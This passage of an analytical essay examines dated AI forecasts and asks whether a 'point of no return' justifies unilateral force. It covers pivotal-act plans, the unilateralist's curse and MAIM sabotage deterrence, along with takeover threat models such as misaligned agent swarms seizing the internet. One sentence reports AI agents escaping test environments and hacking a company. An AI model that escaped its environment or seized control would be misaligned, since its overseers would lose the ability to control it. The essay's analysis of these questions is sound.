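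One of the scenario's co-authors replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it lies roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The co-author added that redating a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, but admitted that pushing for a date between Kokotajlo's view and the others' might have been reasonable.

Another commenter explained the gap by comparing it to project planning. Someone may expect a project to take six months but, when asked to list the steps, write a plan that takes four, because the other two months are for delays and no particular delay is likely enough to include. A detailed scenario will come out too early for the same reason. The reader replied that this made 2027 the date AI would arrive if nothing got in the way, and that a prominent forecaster should be more conservative in public. The commenter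 could imagine someone arguing the opposite, that prudence requires warning people about a danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

The press simplified the forecast further. After Kokotajlo moved his dates later, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the article, he now expected AI systems to take longer to code autonomously and so speed up their own development. The headline presented this as a delay to the possible destruction of humanity. The article's opening also describes only the ending in which a superintelligence destroys humanity, though the scenario has another in which it doesn't.

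Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a reader who has been given a single year for the apocalypse will see a revision as backing down. That reader would also have been wrong here, because by November 2026 the same group's forecasts had moved most of the way back toward the original date. The year in the title hasn't begun yet, so it is too early to say how much it will reduce readers' trust.

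Finding a better wording is hard. The reader who disliked the title had told friends that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and they seemed to find this hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the median and the quartiles, as American colleges do with admission test scores, but the reader thought three numbers would confuse most people. Ord's wording is nearly as brief as naming a single year, and it wouldn't lose credibility if 2030 passed without transformative AI.

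### What a tight date pushes aside

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US objects to how forecast dates affect people who already believe them. She has seen people give up projects that might not have peaked until 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker but worse. They seemed to think that work unfinished by the median date counts for nothing. She wants them to count whatever a project achieves before that date and to remember that the date may be too early.

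Switching to a faster project because of a deadline can do less good even if the forecast is exactly right. Suppose a campaign would achieve 2 units of good in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 6 in 2029, and its organizer expects the point of no return at the end of 2028. The campaign would miss its best year but still achieve 5 units. If the organizer instead spends the first half of 2027 searching for a faster project, and finds one that achieves 2 units a year, it will have achieved only 3 units by the end of 2028. If the point of no return comes a year later than forecast, the organizer ends up with 5 units instead of 11.

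Elmore's argument works for campaigns and organizations, which do some good every year. But a mathematical proof or a treaty may achieve nothing until it is complete, and in that case the date matters as much as the people she criticizes believe.

A reader who replied to Elmore agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought specific forecasts had been very useful in drawing attention to AI, including from governments that would otherwise have been busy with other problems. A specific forecast can also stop people from seeing AI as vaguely inevitable and feeling that they can only hope for the best. Elmore replied that timelines are a poor way to persuade officials or the public, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

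Neither Elmore nor the reader had data. Menon and Zhang's experiment slightly supports Elmore, since nearer dates for job losses generally didn't change the public's responses. But it tested bare dates in a short text, whereas the reader was defending detailed models meant for people who would study them.

### Officials who have heard it before

In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Konrad Seifert gives a reason officials might not respond to a deadline. An acquaintance had urged him to tell diplomats, loudly, that humanity could be finished in two or three years. Seifert thinks this advice misjudges diplomats. Advocates for dozens of causes already bring them detailed forecasts of catastrophe unless someone acts within two to four years, and after a while all of these problems look about equally serious and complicated to them.

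Officials rely on the people around them, perhaps two to five confidants or a team of 15 to 50. These teams have to resist outside pressure, because a team that changed course for every alarmed visitor would soon stop functioning. Even a warning signed by Nobel laureates doesn't overcome that resistance. Officials often need help with something they must get approved next week, and an outsider who provides it may eventually be trusted to point out what they have missed.

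Seifert is describing his experience and offers no data, but his account is plausible. His remedy is slow, though. If it takes two years to gain a minister's trust and two more to pass a law, the work has to start at least four years before the point of no return. Someone who believes that point is three years away doesn't have that long. Seifert seems to allow for this, since he would have outsiders press officials only where the outsiders can accept losing the relationship.

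Washington's reaction to AI executives in the fall of 2026 partly supports him. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers said the executives had become a political liability. Even officials who favor AI wished the executives would talk less about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "panic-inducing commentary", and other lawmakers said that the industry alternates between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance.

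But none of the complaints in Curi's report is about a date that passed, and several have nothing to do with urgency. Officials were angry that Amodei had met with President Trump without mentioning safety incidents that affected government websites. (Anthropic says it briefed the government when it had finished its reviews.) They were also confused by an Anthropic bill that would have overridden state AI laws, which the company had broadly opposed. This conduct would have damaged trust in the company even if it had never given a warning.

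Governments in general haven't stopped listening either. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. Many people announced alarming dates during those four years. Their warnings may have helped or hindered, but they evidently didn't make officials lose interest in AI.

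### Who gains from the urgency?

Rivals' simpler response to a warning is to ask who profits from it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits of frontier models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that the requirements are fixed costs that a big company with a single family of models can absorb but businesses that build many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

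The arithmetic supports his argument. At Anthropic's May 2026 sales rate of $47 billion a year, a hypothetical $47 million compliance bill would take 0.1% of its annual revenue. The same bill would bankrupt a company with $10 million in sales. Critics raised the same fear when other AI leaders proposed an international certification system in the summer, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), because the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get certified.

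That is a reason to design the rules differently, for instance by exempting developers whose models fall below a capability threshold. It doesn't show that the danger is distant or that Amodei is insincere. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, so the exemption would have to be narrow. They also report that Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by six weeks. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would have had no reason to do this, although a short delay also brings publicity for fairly little sacrifice.

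A deadline makes the charge of self-interest harder to answer. Legislators who believe they have a year will rely on whoever can draft a technical bill quickly, probably the AI companies. Opponents then have less time to find the clauses that favor the companies. Anyone who pushes for speed and would benefit from the result should expect suspicion, even if the forecast is honest.

The charge is much weaker against people with nothing to sell. Kokotajlo has left OpenAI, and PauseAI wants to stop the companies from building their most valuable products. But people who hear the same warning from campaigners and chief executives may not distinguish between the two groups, so the campaigners could lose credibility because of the executives' motives.

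### The Red Lines campaign and the end of 2026

One prominent AI deadline is about to expire. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Kokotajlo. The organizers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, said governments must act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes." They justified the date by arguing that waiting could leave less technical and political room for effective action, and by citing a forecast that AI systems might be able to copy themselves across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

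The organizers demanded an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but their own plan for that date was only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Negotiations that started in December couldn't produce an enforceable agreement the same month. The organizers presumably knew this and hoped that a bold date would speed up the first steps.

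Some of those steps happened. The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call for AI to remain under human control.

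The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, didn't act together. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation mentions an American deal with China, but describes it as narrow and limited to AI incidents.

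In November six countries and ten AI companies met in Paris to sign the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. CeSIA said it lacked teeth, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

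On November 23, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). So the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, and there is already another deadline in late 2027.

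The campaign's date was a request to governments rather than a prediction, although it resembles the moving deadline that Asayama and colleagues warned about. If governments ignore the request, the failure is theirs. The organizers risk their credibility only through the reason they gave, that a window was closing. In January 2027 someone will ask them whether the window has closed. They could answer that it has narrowed, which may well be true, but they never said how to measure it.

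CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect had already adjusted their message in September. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalled the original deadline and asked governments to open negotiations "now", without setting a new one. It gave priority to limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. The original campaign had covered everything from nuclear weapons and mass surveillance to children's safety. The statement still mentions several of these harms, but the approaching deadline may have lowered their priority. New evidence about AI that does AI research could equally explain the change.

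No one can say how much the deadline achieved. The workshops might not have happened so quickly without it. But in 2026 AI agents also broke out of their test environments and hacked another company, which probably worried heads of government more than the petition's deadline did.

### Do groups need to know where the threshold is?

Defenders of deadlines can cite experiments in which people failed to cooperate because they didn't know where the danger began. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people decide how much money to contribute to avoid a shared loss. When a group knew that it needed 150 contributions, it usually reached the threshold. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

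A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Ten players have ten tokens each, worth €1 apiece, and everyone loses €15 if the group's contributions fall below a threshold. If the players know the threshold is 50 tokens and each plans to give five, a player who holds one back saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody who trusts the others has a reason to give less.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tokens. Each token reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth

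0.01 × €15 = €0.15

to the player who gives it. The token costs €1, so a selfish player keeps it. For the whole group it would have been worth €1.50, so all ten would be better off if everyone gave everything, and yet each has a reason not to.

More generally, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *w* tokens, a token given within that range is worth €15/*w* to the giver, so contributing pays as long as *w* is less than 15. The players therefore need to know the threshold fairly well, though not exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in their second paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

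These results suggest that vagueness about a threshold does harm. They don't support a falsely precise date, though, because the players in the experiments believed the threshold they were told, and it was correct. A government that knows forecasters disagree by decades won't treat 2027 as a known threshold just because a campaign names that year. And all the players accepted that they would lose money if they fell short, whereas the governments that would have to cooperate on AI disagree about how serious the danger is.

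The thresholds in these games are also amounts of effort rather than dates. With a date, governments know how long they have, but each can still hope that the others will do enough. They could get closer to the game with a known threshold by agreeing on an observable limit, such as the common, independently verified threshold for self-improving AI that CeSIA and its partners propose. Breaking that limit wouldn't automatically cost anyone €15, so governments would have to impose the penalty themselves, but they could do so without knowing the year of the point of no return.

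### What a missed date costs

In 2023, after many leading AI scientists and executives had signed warnings about extinction, one supporter of such warnings worried that they had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the warnings would look silly by 2028, and politicians who had staked their reputations on them would be embarrassed. People would then be hardest to persuade just as the most dangerous period began.

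Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. A skeptic expected people to enjoy the benefits, see no catastrophe and conclude that the "doomers" had held back something harmless. So far the first reply has held up better. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and its failures have been serious enough to reach the Security Council. People who can see the danger growing are less likely to dismiss a warning because its date was wrong.

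Whether a date is worth stating depends on how much useful action it brings and how much trust it later costs. Suppose that a warning with a date produces 10 units of useful action and one with a range produces 6. If the date passes quietly, distrust costs the campaign 5 units later on. With a probability *q* of a quiet date, the dated warning is better when

10 − 5*q* > 6,

that is, when *q* is below 80%. A year by which the event has a 25% chance of happening just qualifies, with 6.25 units. At the 15th percentile, which the co-author of *AI 2027* considered acceptable, the dated warning is worth only 5.75. And if the date doesn't produce any extra action, as the experiment on job losses suggests for the general public, any loss of trust is too much.

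Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and they probably differ between audiences. A funder who reads the whole forecast may do something useful because of the date and won't feel deceived when it moves. A voter who sees only a headline gets less from it and has more reason to feel misled. For that voter, a campaign can keep most of the benefit by attaching the date to a request, such as a vote this session, without mentioning the end of the world. Hulme points to the UN's development goals, which countries are supposed to meet by 2030, though nobody thinks it will be too late to reduce poverty after that.

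AI campaigners can't always say that a missed deadline still leaves time to act, because some of them believe that missing it could be final. They can still say which date is a target and which is a forecast, and how likely they think the forecast is. When the target passes, they can repeat their request without having to explain why a catastrophe hasn't happened.

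## Does a closing window justify drastic action by one actor?

A company or government that believes in a deadline may decide that it has no time left to persuade anyone and has to use force. That could do far more damage than a campaigner's missed deadline, which only makes the campaigner less credible. Critics of climate deadlines similarly worry about governments that declare an emergency. In AI, the main fear is that one company will use its advanced AI to shut down its competitors, or that one state will attack another's AI projects.

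### The closing-window calculation

Suppose an actor can make one attempt to remove the danger from AI. An attempt today would succeed 40% of the time. After two more years of preparation it would succeed 60% of the time, but by then the window may have closed. If *q* is the chance that it closes first, waiting is better only if

0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.4,

that is, if *q* is below one third.

Suppose the true value of *q* is 20%. Waiting then succeeds 48% of the time, and acting today lowers the chance of success by 8 percentage points. An actor that puts *q* at 40% will calculate that waiting succeeds only 36% of the time, so it will act today. Its only mistake is its forecast, and forecasts of AI easily differ by 20 points. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were 30 points apart on whether AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

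Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability *a* now, or *b* later if the window is still open. Acting now has the better odds when the chance of the window closing first is above *q* = 1 − *a*/*b*. If preparation would raise the odds of success only from 40% to 44%, that threshold is about 9%, so almost any deadline looks like a reason to act at once.

The calculation treats a failed attempt as no worse than a missed window. That would be correct if a closed window meant certain catastrophe. But a group can pass its own point of no return while somebody else can still avert the disaster. Suppose other people would have a 30% chance of doing so, and a failed attempt would destroy that chance, for instance by starting a war. Acting today still succeeds 40% of the time. Waiting now succeeds with a probability of

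0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.6 − 0.3*q*,

which is better as long as *q* is below two thirds. If the others' chance is 40%, waiting is better unless the window is certain to close. An actor that mistakes its own point of no return for humanity's will therefore overlook one of the best reasons for restraint.

Other people's reactions can also change *q*. If rivals find out that an actor is preparing to use force, they may speed up their work or hide it. The window then closes sooner, and the actor will probably take this as proof that it was right to prepare.

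### Ten actors with the same option

The danger grows with the number of actors who can do this calculation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each makes an independent estimate of how good the step would be. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

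1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With ten actors who each have a 10% chance of this error, someone takes the harmful step 65% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, someone takes it 89% of the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless, because the outcome depends on the most favorable estimate. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

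In the closing-window case, the actor most optimistic about using force may well be the one who thinks the least time is left. A widely believed forecast that put the point of no return too early could also raise everyone's chance of error at once, say from 10% to 20%. Their errors would no longer be independent, so the formula would overstate the chance that anyone acts. But if they all trusted the same mistaken forecast, several might act together.

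The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. The British might have started without him, since other physicists were close to the same discovery. But he spoke up because of a forecast about a rival, and he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

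Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors reduce their likelihood of acting alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their evidence, discount their own estimates or let the group decide. In one version of the model, each of four actors should proceed only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Even a fairly weak rule would help. If an actor could proceed only when two others had independently reached the same conclusion, ten actors who each had a 10% chance of error would take the harmful step about 7% of the time instead of 65%. With a 20% chance of error, they would still take it 32% of the time.

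Two essays dispute how serious the unilateralist's curse is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for the curse largely escape it, so people are wrong to treat it as afflicting everyone. Bostrom and colleagues say much the same about ideally rational actors, but they doubt that humans can do the necessary calculation. An actor who believes it has a month left is even less likely to do it well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on the original paper's concession that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But Ellsberg is a poor model for someone considering force, because he gave the public information it could judge for itself, while an attack on an AI project gives people no chance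 to decide beforehand whether they want it.

The curse also creates a problem for those who prefer cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it applies equally when any member of a group can spoil a joint effort, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If ten AI companies all have to join a voluntary slowdown, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the slowdown fails 65% of the time. This is an argument for a collective decision that binds everyone, and against letting any one actor decide alone, whether to attack or to opt out.

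### Now or never

States have reasoned about closing windows for much longer than AI companies. A state fights a preemptive war because an attack seems imminent, and a preventive war because power is shifting and it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* that great powers tend to start preventive wars when they fear a steep and unavoidable decline. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on his book and warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

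The declining state's rival can't make a binding promise about how it will behave once it is stronger. Negotiation therefore seems pointless, even if both sides are sincere and the declining state doesn't think its rival is hostile today.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples of preventive attacks considered against nuclear rivals. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place. The Soviet Union got its bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, so people who said the window was closing were right, but the predicted nuclear war hasn't happened. A forecast of a point of no return can likewise be right about the date and wrong about what follows.

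Two cases can't prove that waiting is safe, and the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly led to a nuclear war that would have suggested it wasn't. The case for acting early may also be stronger for AI. The United States could still deter the Soviet Union after 1949, but if a misaligned superintelligence could disable any weapon people might use against it, they would have nothing to deter it with.

### Does the intention alone do harm?

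Some people who expect such a superintelligence have concluded that the world needs a pivotal act, meaning a single large action, often by one group, that decisively removes the danger from AI. In the most debated version, the first company to build a safe AGI uses it to force all other AGI projects to stop. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported this. He argued that planning such an act does harm long before anyone could carry it out.

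The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions and would distrust any new colleague with more conventional views. Some would eventually leave and take knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors would learn that the company was prepared to invade their property, and might fear for their own safety. They would race harder and accept more risk. If the company ever got the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

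Critch accepted two of the plan's premises, that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project probably will if the world lets such projects continue. He denied that the first safe developer must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that a company would have surprising capabilities to show well before it had AGI, and could use them to convince influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He agreed that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he didn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build it.

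In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he described his alternative. The world may well need to change course, but many companies and states could each make part of the change. This takes more coordination than a pivotal act, but Critch considered it safer and easier, because it can proceed in pieces and doesn't require anyone to staff a laboratory with people ready to break into other laboratories. He did not predict that it would succeed.

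Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Critch quotes, had argued that no "weak" pivotal act exists, because anything powerful enough to stop every other project is too powerful to be harmless. Critch agreed and considered this a reason not to trust any single actor with that much power. As an alternative, he imagined a worldwide network that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this only sounded gentler because it was vague. He asked who would control the network, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part.

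He had a point, because any effective worldwide ban would involve coercion somewhere. But it matters who does the coercing. Governments that enforce an agreement have to justify themselves to one another, and at least some of them to voters and courts. The unilateralist's curse is most dangerous when an actor has nobody to catch its error, as when a company acts on its own forecast.

Others who replied to Critch thought the real dispute was whether anyone could persuade institutions to act. One commenter objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Those who share this pessimism can point to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Its risks are much easier to understand than those of misaligned AI, but by 2022 governments had not agreed on a worldwide ban.

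A rough calculation shows how much depends on this pessimism. Suppose coordination alone has a 20% chance of success, and a company's secret plan would work 10% of the time if coordination failed. The plan also frightens people, which lowers the chance of coordination to *c*. The total chance of success is then

*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*),

which is above 20% only if *c* is at least about 11%. So having the plan is worthwhile if it costs coordination less than 9 percentage points. But if coordination had only a 5% chance to begin with, the plan would be worth having even if it ruined coordination completely, because 10% is better than 5%. Critch listed the harms of the intention without estimating either of these chances, so his argument won't move somebody who has already given up on governments.

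The 10% figure is just as doubtful. Shutting down every other project once wouldn't be enough, because governments would treat the company as an enemy and start rebuilding. The company would have to hold them off for years or rule in their place. It would need an AI capable of this and trustworthy enough to be given the job, which is close to the system nobody yet knows how to build. A company with such a system could also use it to help other people defend themselves.

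Events since 2022 have mostly supported Critch's view. Alarming demonstrations did bring in outsiders, and Yudkowsky's institute now focuses on persuading major powers to halt frontier development. But no government has halted it, so the pessimists could still be right.

### Threats between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply similar reasoning to relations between governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to feel threatened by a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. They argue that threatened states would therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and that because each state knows the others can do this, none will dare to build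 superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the major AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance in AI. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper wants states to be open about which projects would provoke a response, agree on how that response would escalate, and allow inspections. It rejects a government-run race for superintelligence because the race would invite attack. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that others had stopped. The paper denies advocating attacks and distinguishes its strategy from a pivotal act. The distinction is fair, since no attack is carried out if deterrence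 works.

But a threat of this kind is stable only while states believe they can safely wait. Hendrycks and colleagues think they can, because the largest data centers are easy to find and hard to defend, and moving one underground would add years to its construction. If a state came to believe that a rival's project would be out of reach next month, it would have to choose between attacking now and losing the chance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that the pursuit of superintelligence could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

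*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, states would have only military strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side needs enough visibility into the other's projects as well as the ability to sabotage them. That visibility may be hard to get. Even with the company's permission to look, METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic about 13 months after the speed-up began. An intelligence service might do better, but it might also get an alarming report about a project that was still years from success.

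Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote *The Manhattan Trap* a few months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, and they argue against racing rather than against deterrence. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, it would be rational for a rival to attack the American project. A rival might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But the assumptions rule out a rival that doesn't understand the stakes, and a rival is unlikely to miss such a large project. If the rival expects to win, the United States can't count on winning. Even a winner might lose control of its AI, or a few people might use the AI to end democracy at home.

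Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Invented payoffs illustrate the difference. Each number is what a state gets, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so the state should hold back if *p* is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival that holds back would be worth more than mutual restraint, say 4 instead of the 2 assumed here. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, so more trust in the rival would not give the state a reason to hold back.

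In a trust dilemma, inspectors who can raise *p* from 40% to 60% may be enough to end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to punish cheating. Which game the states are in depends on what their leaders believe. A president who is confident that American scientists can control a superintelligence, and that nobody will attack first, will put that payoff at 4. Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make inspection easier. In 2026 the two look hard to tell apart, because companies use the models they sell to the public to speed up their own AI research.

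Both papers warn against a bid for monopoly and favor letting states inspect each other's projects. They differ over whether an agreement between states needs to be backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break any treaty without that threat. Katzke and Futerman trust verification more, because they believe informed states would rather not race.

### Urgency as a reason to cooperate

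Belief in a closing window does not seem to lead naturally to force. Many of the people who build frontier AI expect its most dangerous stage within a few years, yet in July 2026 a large group of them asked for cooperation in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The day after its release, the letter had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By one count of an early list, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed. Both companies endorsed the letter.

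The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

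Several people gave a closing window as their reason to start preparing for coordination. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said it was urgent to start building the capacity for verifiable coordination because many experts thought an intelligence explosion was plausible within two years. Mowshowitz argued that without groundwork, coordination would later be impossible, or possible only through much worse mechanisms. Kokotajlo, who did more than anyone to popularize the idea of a point of no return, became more hopeful after the letter that people would choose wisely.

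Some state legislators made the same inference in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together because of "the urgency". They thought coordinating to pace development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

These people can agree on cooperation partly because they haven't yet agreed to give up anything significant. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the July letter still understated the danger, and that much of its wording implied ordinary precautions would be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in the harder of the two games, the prisoner's dilemma, in which no company can risk stopping first. If Axios is right, tools for pacing won't be enough without penalties for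 companies that refuse to use them.

Dario Amodei's proposals go further in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself, moderate the pace of the whole industry, and let the government block a dangerous training run. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

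He wrote that voluntary promises aren't enough because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This reasoning fits the spoiler version of the unilateralist's curse. A legal requirement would take the decision away from the company most likely to defect.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone in the meantime. It has postponed its next training run, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on future ones. These steps restrain Anthropic without forcing anything on other companies. If Amodei has misjudged the danger, Anthropic alone loses some time and revenue. The one real risk to others is that a less careful company takes the lead, and a delay of about six weeks makes that only slightly more likely.

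Whether cooperation will come in time is much less clear. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Stanton quotes one professor of public affairs who expects the incoming Democratic Congress to try to regulate AI and President Trump to veto whatever it passes. Failure to pass a law in one year would not make an attack more likely to work, though anyone who thinks a decisive act is necessary will see it as the failure they predicted.

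### What tips the choice toward force

The signatories of the July letter believe in a closing window and don't trust their competitors to slow down, but they didn't propose an attack. Distrust of rivals therefore can't be enough by itself to lead someone to propose one. People who want a pivotal act also distrust the institutions that might restrain those rivals, and they must be confident that their forecast is right and that their attempt would work.

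Amodei thinks the danger is close wherever AI comes from, but his recommendations depend on how far he trusts the other side and whether anyone could enforce a deal. For American companies, which share a government with Anthropic, he recommends common rules and outside inspectors. With China, he supports a safety agreement if one is possible, but he also wants strict export controls and a ban on remote access to data centers because he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman cite this as the kind of statement that could make China or Russia consider a preemptive attack.

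Defenders of the point of no return can therefore say, mostly correctly, that the forecast supplies only *q* and that the rest of the closing-window calculation comes from other beliefs. But the framing influences those beliefs. It directs attention to what one group can still do and makes it easy to count everything after the date as lost, which is the mistake that lowered the threshold for action from two thirds to one third.

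As the forecast deadline approaches, planning also becomes biased toward force, because cooperation usually takes longer to arrange. A treaty may take three years and a national law one, while a company or an air force could act within weeks. A planner who expects the point of no return in five years can still try all of these, and has good reason to start with the treaty because it takes longest. With three months left, the same planner can only use force or give up, even if their trust in others and their confidence in the forecast haven't changed.

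Planning around a point of no return therefore favors cooperation early on and force as the deadline nears. People who plan this way should decide well in advance who may declare an emergency, what evidence they would need, and who else has to agree, because an actor who first considers these questions in the final months will probably answer them alone.

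## Does one date hide the different deadlines of different actors?

Anyone who says it is too late should specify which actors they mean. A researcher may have too little time to finish a useful study while their country's legislature can still pass a law. If that legislature gives up, a group of governments may still reach an agreement. These actors have different powers and need different amounts of time to use them. A planner who gives them all the same deadline may drop work that could still be finished in time, or rely on an actor for whom it is already too late.

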